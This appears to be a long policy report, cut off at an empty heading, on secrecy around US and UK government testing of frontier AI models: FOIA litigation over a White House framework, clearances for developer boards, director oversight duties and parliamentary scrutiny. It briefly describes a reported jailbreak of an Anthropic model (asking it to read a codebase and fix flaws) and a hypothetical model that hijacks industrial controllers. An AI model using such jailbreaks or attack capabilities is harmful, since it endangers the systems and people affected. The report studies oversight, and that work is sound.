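Exemption 3 makes it particularly difficult to obtain information from the NSA. A 1959 statute allows the agency to withhold information about its functions and activities, and courts have read this broadly. The NSA could probably refuse to reveal how many models it had tested, even if the number were unclassified.

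Exemption 5 covers several legal privileges. The deliberative process privilege protects discussion before a decision but generally not the final policy, because agencies could otherwise govern by secret law. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents.

Since 2016, agencies that withhold records have also had to foresee actual harm from disclosure, unless a law forbids releasing them. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) confirmed in its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) that its reply letters tell requesters it has considered whether disclosure would cause harm.

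An agency can refuse to say whether records exist if the answer would itself reveal exempt information. The FBI did this in the case about social media payments. If the NSA gave the same reply about its test of a particular model, the requester would not normally get an index.

### How far judges defer on national security

In 1973 the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not let judges review whether an agency had classified a document properly. Congress amended the Act the following year, over President Ford's veto, to let judges do so and read the document in private if necessary.

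Judges have used this power cautiously. They give "substantial weight" to an official's sworn explanation of how disclosure might cause harm. The federal appeals court in Washington, which decides many of these cases, asks whether the explanation is logical or plausible. A vague explanation, a contradiction or evidence of bad faith can still defeat the agency's claim, but judges rarely order the release of information that an agency says is classified.

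A reasonable argument for this caution is that a judge may not know how a foreign intelligence service would use an apparently harmless detail. But the caution greatly weakens the rule that the agency must justify its secrecy. A plaintiff who wants records on AI testing is therefore more likely to succeed by asking for unclassified ones, as Protect Democracy tried to do.

### The Protect Democracy case

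Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that campaigns against what it sees as a drift toward authoritarian government. On 7 August 2026 it sent requests to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) listed six categories of records:

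- the full text of the framework;
- the companies taking part in it, or considered for it;
- the legal authority for it;
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same executive order;
- the companies involved in GOLD EAGLE;
- the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE.

ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). Its resources may well have been limited, since it had one full-time contract specialist for FOIA work, with help from its lawyers. It had proposed its first FOIA regulations only that March (Office of the National Cyber Director, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, 2026). Protect Democracy treated the reply as a refusal to expedite and appealed the next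 day.

Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. The ordinary deadline of 20 working days would have passed on 4 September, so the suit initially concerned whether the agencies should have expedited the request. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the records would soon lose much of their value. The legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and new models were already being reviewed under rules that outsiders could not examine. The group asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

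Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sought the procedures, the terms and the names of those involved, and disclaimed any interest in classified information, including the benchmark and the threshold. The group argued that secrecy about what it sought also prevents other forms of accountability, because Congress cannot oversee a program without seeing its terms and a court cannot review a government action it cannot identify.

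The science office responded quickly with 132 pages of almost entirely redacted records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records showed little beyond the involvement of the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein.

On 15 September the parties filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. It no longer asked directly which developers took part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

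### The 30 withheld records

On 30 October, ONCD sent a letter on behalf of all four agencies, refusing to release any records. The Information reported the refusal from a copy of the letter. The most detailed account, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), summarizes the letter and its Vaughn index. According to that account, the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and concluded that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

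| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 records, mostly emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

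The government argued mainly that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording does not exactly match any of the three classification levels in Executive Order 13526, which requires "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret and "serious damage" for Secret, so it does not show how highly the government had classified the records. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. It claimed Exemption 4 because it had derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes. Its Exemption 5 claims covered presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

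The claim about customer lists is fairly strong. Companies commonly keep such lists private, and a foreign intelligence service might want to know which firms had early access to a powerful hacking model. The counterargument is that the government's choice of partners is an official decision, even if a company supplied the names. The agencies could also have released the emails with the names removed, unless the rest was secret too.

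The Exemption 3 claim is harder to assess. The 2015 law protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. Instructions for submitting a model don't obviously count as either. The government could argue that trusted partners' early access is a defensive measure because they use it to fix their systems, but this argument would stretch the term's meaning and would not cover every line of the framework.

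Exemption 5 is probably enough to justify withholding the draft order, because the document predates the president's decision and apparently contains legal advice. The administration has taken a similar position on other legal memos. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reports that the Justice Department refused to release a memo justifying the president's acceptance of a jet from Qatar, and that a White House official called the refusal "standard procedure". Requesters will seldom learn through FOIA what lawyers told a president, even when the advice concerns whether a program is legal.

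Exemption 5 fits the framework itself less well. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. The government would struggle to describe a finished policy as internal deliberation after showing it to the companies it concerns. It might reply that the 31 July file is a draft that differs from the final version, or that the file is a communication with the president.

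The government released none of the 60 pages, but its index gives some details of the process. The framework is seven pages long, so unless it has annexes it cannot describe the review in much detail. The first message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules, which fits OpenAI's statement in June that the government had asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

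The index has no entry for the GOLD EAGLE terms. Perhaps nobody wrote them down or the search missed them. Protect Democracy could ask the court to examine how the agencies searched. The draft order is the only record the government cited on legal authority. The Justice Department, which is not a defendant, might have a fuller legal opinion.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November, and no later ruling has been reported.

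### Did the framework become classified?

Protect Democracy had good reason to expect an unclassified document, because Order 14409 classifies only the benchmarking process. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official also explained on 3 August why the administration would not publish the framework, saying that it was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Less than three months later, the government claimed Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information.

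These positions could be consistent. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or may not have known that part of the document was classified. If the framework quotes the secret threshold, for instance, the government could withhold that passage but would still have to explain why it could not release the rest.

The government may also have classified the document after the official spoke. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify information after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only if the information has not already been released and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision for each document. An agency cannot do this just to defeat the request. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition, which might matter to smaller developers who have never seen the rules.

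The remark alone probably won't force disclosure. Courts generally find that an agency has waived secrecy only if someone officially and publicly disclosed the same specific information. The complaint attributes the quotation to an unnamed official, while *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) attributes it to a spokesperson. A named spokesperson would be stronger evidence of official disclosure, but neither version reveals what the framework contains. Showing the document to companies doesn't by itself establish public disclosure either, since the government can share classified information with cleared company staff.

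The remark is still useful evidence about the document's status in August. A judge could ask who in the government classified the framework and when, how the copies shown to companies were marked, and whether everyone who read them had a clearance. If the companies received an unmarked copy in August and the government classified it only after the lawsuit began, the government would need a good explanation for the timing. If the copy was marked classified from the start, the official was probably wrong.

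### The September coalition letter

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group; Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. According to The Next Web, the signatories disagree about almost everything else in technology policy.

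The organizations accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but they asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest developers disadvantaged smaller and open-source labs, and that Congress needed to see the government's approach before writing its own rules.

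This is a reasonable compromise, and close to what FOIA's rule on separable parts would require. But the administration had no legal duty to answer, and seven weeks later it refused to release any part of the document.

### Declassification review

Under Executive Order 13526, anyone can also request a mandatory declassification review of a specific classified document, which requires the agency to reconsider whether the document still needs to be secret. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives.

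The panel has an advantage over a judge because its members work with classified information professionally and need not defer to the agency. It has declassified at least part of most documents it has ruled on. But an agency can take a year over the initial review, and an appeal to the panel can take several more. The requester cannot then challenge the panel's decision in court, as they could an agency's decision under FOIA.

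Requesters cannot currently use this route to obtain the framework, because the order excludes information that is the subject of pending litigation. The order also excludes material from the sitting president's White House staff. Restricted Data falls under the Energy Department's separate rules, so a requester could not ask the panel to review the NNSA's nuclear test questions.

An NSA report on a model that has been on sale for years would be a better candidate for declassification review. The requester would need to identify the report, which is difficult when the agency publishes no list of its tests. Even after declassifying the report, the NSA could try to withhold it under the 1959 law. The review process will probably be more useful to historians studying the first AI tests than to people deciding whether to trust this year's tests.

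### What a judge would not decide

Protect Democracy did not request test results, so it would not get any even if it won on every point. It would get seven pages of procedure, a draft order and the names of some trusted partners. These records could show who decides, how a company applies and perhaps how the government chooses partners.

A FOIA judge also has no reason to ask whether a test was any good. Suppose the NSA tried an easy version of its benchmark, stopped after two days and wrongly concluded that a model was harmless. The judge would decide only whether the report was properly classified and could therefore be withheld. Even if the judge ordered its release, someone else would have to find the mistake. FOIA does not require officials to answer questions or create records, so if the testers never wrote down why they stopped, the agency would have no record of their reasons to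 release.

A court might come closer to reviewing the quality of a test if a developer sued over a decision based on it. The judge could ask whether officials had considered the evidence and explained their reasoning, but would be unlikely to second-guess the technical findings. The government might also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of the case.

CAISI is probably the most promising target for a request, because most of its evaluations appear to be unclassified and the NSA's special statute would not normally cover them. A requester could ask for the testing agreements and a list of completed evaluations, with the model, dates and staff hours for each. Developers might object that the list would reveal unreleased products, but that objection weakens once a model is on sale. A nondisclosure agreement also does not by itself exempt a record from FOIA. With the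 list, a committee or an inspector general would at least know which evaluations to ask for.

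## What a developer's board can learn

The public can sue for records of a classified evaluation, but the directors of the company that built the model may also be denied its findings. Secrecy law applies to directors as it does to anyone else, even though their staff handed the model over and may have worked with the testers. The board can stop the model's release, a power that Order 14409 does not give the NSA, but it may have to make that decision without knowing what the government found.

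### Why the company may not hear

Order 14409 tells agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the secret threshold. A company could learn that its model is "covered" without learning which ability met the threshold.

An agency sometimes has good reason to say so little. If a model broke into a system through a software flaw that only the NSA knew about, describing the break-in would reveal the flaw, but the company's engineers would need that kind of detail to improve the safeguards. The NNSA avoided this problem by giving Anthropic an unclassified list of warning signs, though not every finding can be turned into such a list.

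An agency that wants to share a result can do so only with someone who may lawfully receive it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), an "authorized person" must be eligible for access, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need the information for classified work. Someone who already holds the information decides whether another person needs it, so a clearance alone does not entitle an employee to see a test report.

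The company normally also needs its own clearance, usually called a facility clearance. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for one itself and needs a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it. Until the clearance is granted, neither the company nor its employees may see anything classified under this program. The company must be organized and located in the United States and free of excessive foreign control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google would presumably have to receive a classified result through an American part of its business.

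An agency can provide access more quickly by sponsoring a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined agreement, or by granting access directly to an individual, outside the industrial program. The second option would probably suit a one-time briefing for a director.

### Clearing directors or excluding them

At a cleared company, the senior management official, the facility security officer, and the official in charge of guarding against insider threats must each hold a clearance at the same level as the company's. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. The senior management official, often the chief executive, has ultimate authority over the facility, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* also require that official to stay fully informed of its classified operations.

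Directors are among a company's key management personnel, the people with direct or indirect authority over its management. The agency responsible for the company's clearance either requires each of these people to hold a personal clearance or allows the board to exclude them from classified information by passing a resolution and sending the agency a copy. The board can also exclude a director from only the higher levels, so that someone cleared for Secret information never sees anything Top Secret.

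The current text does not require the chair of the board to have a clearance. An older Defense Department template, *Resolution for Exclusion of Certain Directors or Officers*, included the chair among those who had to qualify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for its licensees, *Key personnel*, is close to the current text because the only people it always requires to have clearances are the senior management official and the security officer.

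The resolution's wording is a little awkward for an AI developer. The board must affirm that the excluded director "will not require" classified information and has no position from which to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. That makes sense for a manufacturer with one secret product line, but a director who votes on whether to release a model arguably does require the government's finding about it. The board could reply, probably correctly, that a commercial release is not a classified contract, but a shareholder's lawyer might still quote the resolution after a disaster.

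Excluded directors get one regular briefing. The company must inspect its own security program at least once a year, and the senior management official must certify that the other key managers have been briefed on the results. The inspection covers how well the company protects secrets, so a director could hear every year that the company was guarding an NSA report properly but never learn the report's contents.

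A company can also keep its classified work in a subsidiary, because the government considers parent and subsidiary separately. If only the subsidiary has a clearance, the parent's directors may decide on releases without any access to the classified work.

### Following one finding into the boardroom

In a hypothetical case, NSA testers find that an unreleased model can take over a common type of industrial controller without human help, using a flaw that the NSA knows about but the manufacturer does not. The finding is Top Secret. The developer has nine directors: the chief executive, one outside director with a clearance, and seven others without one.

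| Person | What they may learn | What they may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| NSA tester | The whole finding | The finding, to authorized people, if the agency decides that sharing it is appropriate |
| Cleared engineer at the developer | Whatever the agency shares | The same, but only to other authorized people who need it |
| Chief executive | The same, if cleared to that level | A decision to delay, and any facts the agency confirms are unclassified |
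| Cleared outside director | The same, if the agency accepts that a director needs it | A vote and a recommendation, without the secret reasons |
| The other seven directors | Process facts, and the recommendation | Whatever the company's nondisclosure terms permit |

The engineer has the hardest job. Federal rules treat paraphrasing a secret as "derivative classification", so the paraphrase is secret too. If the engineer writes in the company's chat system that the model is alarmingly good with industrial controllers, that message puts classified information on a system not approved to hold it. Even asking colleagues to run more tests on controllers could reveal the finding.

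The chief executive can delay the release without explaining why. A sensible chief executive would ask the NSA for an unclassified statement that the board's seven uncleared directors could act on, such as "the government has raised a serious concern about version 3, and we should not release it until a second test is complete".

It is more worrying if the chief executive thinks the NSA is exaggerating. He or she might tell the board that the model "has completed government testing", which is true but misleading. The engineer knows about the finding but cannot describe it to correct that impression. The engineer can probably ask the agency to brief the cleared director, or go to an inspector general if the law covers the company's staff. The cleared director could then vote against the release and urge the other directors to do the same, but they would have to decide how far to trust a colleague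 who could not give reasons.

### The June directive against Anthropic

Anthropic has had to act on a finding it could not fully see, although nobody has shown that the finding was classified. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, it received a Commerce Department directive that led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic staff, from using the models, and that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. In its records lawsuit, Protect Democracy told the court that the company had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never used export controls for a comparable purpose.

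Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence". The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable that essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and it found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. It said that it and several outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch without anyone finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

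Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, but it had some outside support. AP reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives had signed a letter calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

The government's account is much less detailed. The department's stated concern, the narrow jailbreak mentioned in the senators' August letter, matches Anthropic's understanding of it but does not explain such a drastic step. A secret finding, perhaps from the test of Mythos on classified systems, might explain both the haste and the lack of detail, but there is no public evidence of a connection. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, which is easier to understand if the concern was narrow or if Anthropic had dealt with it by then.

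Anthropic could test the claim it had heard by trying the same task on other companies' models. If the government had relied on a classified result, most of the company's staff and directors could not have tested it. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

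### The duty to monitor critical risks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have a well-developed doctrine on what directors must try to find out, named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company. Directors can be liable if they made no effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Judges have called a *Caremark* claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

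Two later cases made it somewhat less difficult where a company's main product can kill people. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three customers. The court let the shareholders' suit go ahead because the board apparently had no system for hearing about food safety. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to the two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner.

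The judge in the Boeing case was ruling on unproven allegations. According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board heard about it only when managers chose to raise it, which they did in reassuring reports. Boeing's own analysis had found that a fault in the flight-control software would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognize and respond to it, but nothing suggested that the board had heard about this finding before the first crash. The board's first call after that crash was optional. The case later settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports.

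Boeing's directors also argued that they had overseen safety by tracking the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the aircraft. The judge rejected this because the board had tracked certification for the sake of production schedules and revenue. Directors of an AI company who relied on the NSA's silence would be making much the same argument.

It is debatable whether a court would extend these cases to AI. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) read *Marchand* as no great change in the law. Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, whereas Order 14409 is voluntary, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks when the company broke no law. But California's SB 53 imposes legal duties on large developers over catastrophic risk, and Ropes & Gray warns that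 voluntary schemes tend to become standards of care once most of an industry has joined. A developer whose model helped criminals shut down a power grid would struggle to persuade a judge that dangerous capabilities had been a side issue for its board.

### Supervising the process

An uncleared board can probably meet its legal duty without reading classified information. The duty is to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and then monitor it. The judge in the Boeing case stressed that directors have wide discretion to fit the system to their industry. A board has a good reason to use an unusual system if secrecy law limits what it can read.

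Another case suggests that a board's oversight process matters a great deal, even when the company has done wrong. Shareholders sued the directors of Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, after it paid $209.2 million to settle claims over how its system dispensed boxes of five pens. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* reports that the board had received updates and discussed the matter at several meetings, and that the court dismissed the oversight claims.

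A board that took this seriously might adopt rules like the following:

- Management tells a named board committee about every government test, including the model version, the dates and whether the company has received a result.
- At least one outside director seeks a clearance and access to adverse findings.
- An adverse finding automatically stops the release until that director has been briefed and the committee has voted.
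- Cleared employees can go to that director without the chief executive's permission.
- The company runs its own tests of the same general abilities.

The last rule might be the most useful because it gives the whole board results it can normally read. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's independent results are normally not classified. Restricted Data on nuclear weapons is the main exception. The company would have to plan its tests before hearing the government's finding, or be able to show that it had not designed them around classified information.

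In *Marchand*, the court counted it against Blue Bell that the minutes did not show that warnings had reached the board. A developer's minutes cannot contain a classified finding, so a shareholder who inspected them might also find no sign of a warning. Once the agency had confirmed that the information was unclassified, the committee could record that a cleared director had received a government briefing on a certain date and recommended a delay.

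Supervising the process would not protect the board if the one or two people who read the finding misjudged it. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, committees and experts, so the uncleared majority might be legally safe if they followed a cleared colleague who was wrong. But a second cleared director would at least give them another opinion.

### Three developers compared

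OpenAI has given a board committee more power over releases than most companies have. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would be an independent board committee. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a release. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until earlier that year.

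Nakasone is the best-known example of a director who would understand an NSA finding. Former officials often keep their clearances, but as far as is publicly known, neither he nor OpenAI has confirmed that he has access to the results of these tests. If he has access, he could base a vote on a finding he could not explain to an uncleared chair.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. Under Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, since rewritten, executives were to share their reports on a model's capabilities, and their decisions, with both the board and the Trust. Neither could have received the classified parts of such a report without clearances. The trustees may also count as key management personnel because they indirectly influence how the company is run. If so, the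 board might have to pass a resolution excluding them, even though they elect directors. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, has held national security posts in government, but it is not public whether he has a current clearance.

At Google DeepMind, internal councils of executives and researchers are the first to review safety evidence under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Councils like these have more technical knowledge than most boards. But they consist of managers, and Alphabet's directors would depend on those managers to report bad news, as Boeing's directors depended on theirs.

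Few people would expect a company to announce which of its directors hold clearances, partly for the directors' security. Federal rules also forbid companies to use a facility clearance for advertising. A developer could still disclose, without naming anyone, that at least one outside director has access to the government's findings.

### What investors may read

Two nearly identical 1968 securities rules in the Code of Federal Regulations bar classified information from company filings, even when another rule would require its disclosure. *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* covers the documents that companies use to sell securities, including the prospectus for an initial public offering. The second rule, which has the same title and is reprinted by ChanRobles, covers annual reports, proxy statements and other regular filings.

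Before leaving the information out, however, the company must take it to the relevant agency, which provides a written statement that the information is classified or that its status is undecided. The company files this statement in place of the missing material. An investor who saw the statement beside a paragraph about a new model would know that the government was keeping something about the model secret, and that alone might move the share price.

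The rules protect only information classified under an executive order. They would not excuse a company from disclosing an unclassified CAISI result that was important to investors, even if the company had promised CAISI to keep it confidential. They also do not permit misleading statements. A developer that had received the hypothetical finding about industrial controllers could lawfully omit it, but should not then tell investors that government testers had found no serious problems. Its lawyers might prefer to say nothing about government testing, which would leave investors knowing less about the tests than before.

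Directors sign the registration statement for a share offering and can be personally liable for errors in it. Directors without clearance would need the cleared executive and the agency to tell them whether a sentence was misleading, without explaining why.

### The September accord, embedded evaluators and Illinois

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it. Sitting on the committee would not give a director a security clearance. But agencies may grant access to anyone they choose, so the administration could easily arrange for one or two members of each committee to read the findings on their own company's models.

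The government already works with boards in this way at some foreign-owned companies. According to ISI Defense, which advises defense contractors, the board of such a company must have a permanent Government Security Committee, and the government vets its outside directors. These committees exist to keep secrets from a foreign owner, so their members would need different expertise to judge an AI test.

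The outside auditor would face a higher barrier, because an auditing firm normally needs its own facility clearance. A developer that already has one could sponsor its auditor if the audit required access to classified information, though the government would still decide whether to grant the clearance. The auditor would then depend on the developer for both its fee and its access, so a government sponsor would be better.

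Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company and examine its models during development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed in September 2026 to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. They would mostly see the company's own evidence, which is usually unclassified, and would see the NSA's results only if the NSA agreed. This could help a board whose members lack security clearances, because evaluators who have never read a classified report can describe everything they find. If they reported that a model was dangerous after executives had said that government testing went well, the directors would know to ask why the two accounts differed.

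Illinois's audit law cannot give auditors access to the classified results either, because a state cannot clear anyone to read federal secrets and only a federal agency could grant that access. Auditors could more usefully check whether anyone told the board that the test had taken place, whether the released model was the version the government had examined, and whether the company changed its plans after the test.

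## Parliamentary oversight in Britain and other countries

Britain has a committee of legislators who routinely read secret intelligence, but its remit does not list UK AISI, the civilian institute that tests AI models. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government then broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office also includes some of the intelligence staff the committee oversees, but the move did not by itself bring UK AISI under the committee's oversight.

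### How the Intelligence and Security Committee works

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own members. Ministers may not serve. The members choose their chair, and in 2020 they passed over Boris Johnson's preferred candidate.

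The ISC may examine the spending, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that is Britain's closest counterpart to the NSA. It may examine other security work only if its memorandum of understanding with the prime minister covers that work.

When the ISC asks for information, the agency or minister must either supply it or say that a secretary of state has decided to withhold it. The explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* give two grounds for withholding. The first is that the information is sensitive and national security requires keeping it from the committee. The second is that the minister would think it proper to refuse the same information to an ordinary House of Commons committee, for reasons that may go beyond national security. The second ground is surprisingly broad, since the ISC exists to see information that ordinary committees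 can't.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has no right to demand information about current operations. It said in a July 2025 statement that it can still examine them if ministers agree, and that it has often done so. A routine benchmark of AI models looks more like policy or administration than an operation, so the ISC could probably demand details of one that GCHQ ran. GCHQ might have a better case for refusing if the test involved attacking live government networks.

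Before the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) publishes a report, the agencies it oversees may request redactions. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains that the agencies must show how publication would cause damage. If the ISC rejects a request and the agency believes publication would seriously damage national security, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The report then goes to the prime minister, who can require the ISC to remove anything he or she considers harmful to the agencies' work. Unlike the congressional committees, the ISC has no procedure for overriding that decision.

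The Act requires the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to state in each report whether it has omitted anything on these grounds, and the ISC marks every cut with three asterisks. It can also send the omitted material to the prime minister in a secret report. The committee says the government must respond to a published report within 60 days.

The process can be very slow. The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) finished its report on Iran in November 2023, and officials were still checking it in March 2025, partly because an election had left Britain without a committee for more than six months. A report on AI tests that took this long would describe models that few people still used.

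### Whether the remit reaches UK AISI

In March 2026 the Intelligence and Security Committee listed eight bodies it oversees, and UK AISI was not among them. No addition has been announced since. The list includes two Cabinet Office units (the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat) but not the whole department.

The Investment Security Unit, which vets foreign takeovers for security risks, is a close precedent. The government moved it from the business department to the National Security Secretariat, which the ISC oversees, but left the Commons business committee to scrutinise it. The ISC complained that nobody had adequately explained how that committee could scrutinise the unit without routine access to secret information. The July 2026 changes returned the unit to the business department.

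The ISC can, however, oversee some of the institute's partners. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named several of them in February 2025, when the government gave UK AISI its present name.

| Body | Role | Does the ISC oversee it? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models | No |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Provides cyber expertise | Yes, as part of GCHQ |
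| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Helps assess risks from frontier AI | Not listed |
| Home Office | Works with UK AISI's criminal misuse team | Only its Homeland Security Group |

The ISC could therefore ask GCHQ what its cyber specialists contributed to a test and what they concluded. If it were examining GCHQ's work on AI, it could probably also ask the Cabinet Office for related papers, because the Act covers requests the committee makes to any government department in the course of its functions. Neither route gives it a right to inspect the institute's testing program.

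The ISC argued in its annual report that it should oversee all the government's intelligence and security activities, including those of bodies the memorandum does not list. Ministers had told Parliament much the same during debates on the 2013 Act, but the memorandum has not been revised since. In July 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, met the committee, the first meeting between a prime minister and the ISC in over ten years. According to the ISC's *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2025), they agreed to work together on the committee's remit.

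Even with the right remit, the ISC would have struggled to judge a cyber benchmark. For 2024–25, the Cabinet Office cut the committee's staff allocation to nine full-time posts, from about 15 in 2013, and the ISC said it could not bring in subject experts. The government has since agreed to 15 more posts. The Cabinet Office also employs the ISC's staff. The committee wants to end this arrangement because the ISC already oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. Adding UK AISI to the ISC's remit would worsen this conflict of interest.

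### What other committees have asked

The Commons science committee used to be the natural overseer of UK AISI. In February 2025 the science secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to its chair to explain the institute's change of name. Since the science department was broken up, it has been less clear which committee should take the lead. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers the Cabinet Office, but the business committee has been the most active.

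The business committee had trouble even arranging a meeting with UK AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026) complained that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The department's break-up may explain some of the delay, but the committee had asked only for a meeting, which needn't have involved secrets.

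In November the committee published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for Growth*. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarizes the committee's proposals, which include a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with the power to stop a model's release. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, such as the lack of a legal right to test a model. All ten concern the developers or the government's powers over them, not the quality of UK AISI's own tests.

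Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticized the lack of any statutory power behind the institute's work and called for an independent oversight body, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more concerned about dependence on the United States. In July 2026 it warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that American restrictions on some AI models showed the risk of relying on allies.

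Neither the ISC nor the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy appears to have published anything on secret AI testing in 2025 or 2026. In March 2026 the ISC's two announced inquiries were about cloud computing and a leak of data about Afghan applicants for resettlement. The ISC does not comment on unannounced work, so it may have looked at the subject in private.

In a December 2023 reply to the ISC, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 5th December 2023* (2023), the government said that classification is not a reason to withhold information from parliamentary committees and that there are agreed ways to provide sensitive material. The ISC answers that other committees lack vetted staff, secure computers and storage. Both claims can be true, because a minister could show a committee a secret test report for an afternoon, but members who could not keep reports would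 find it hard to compare one with the next.

### What a British legislator can learn

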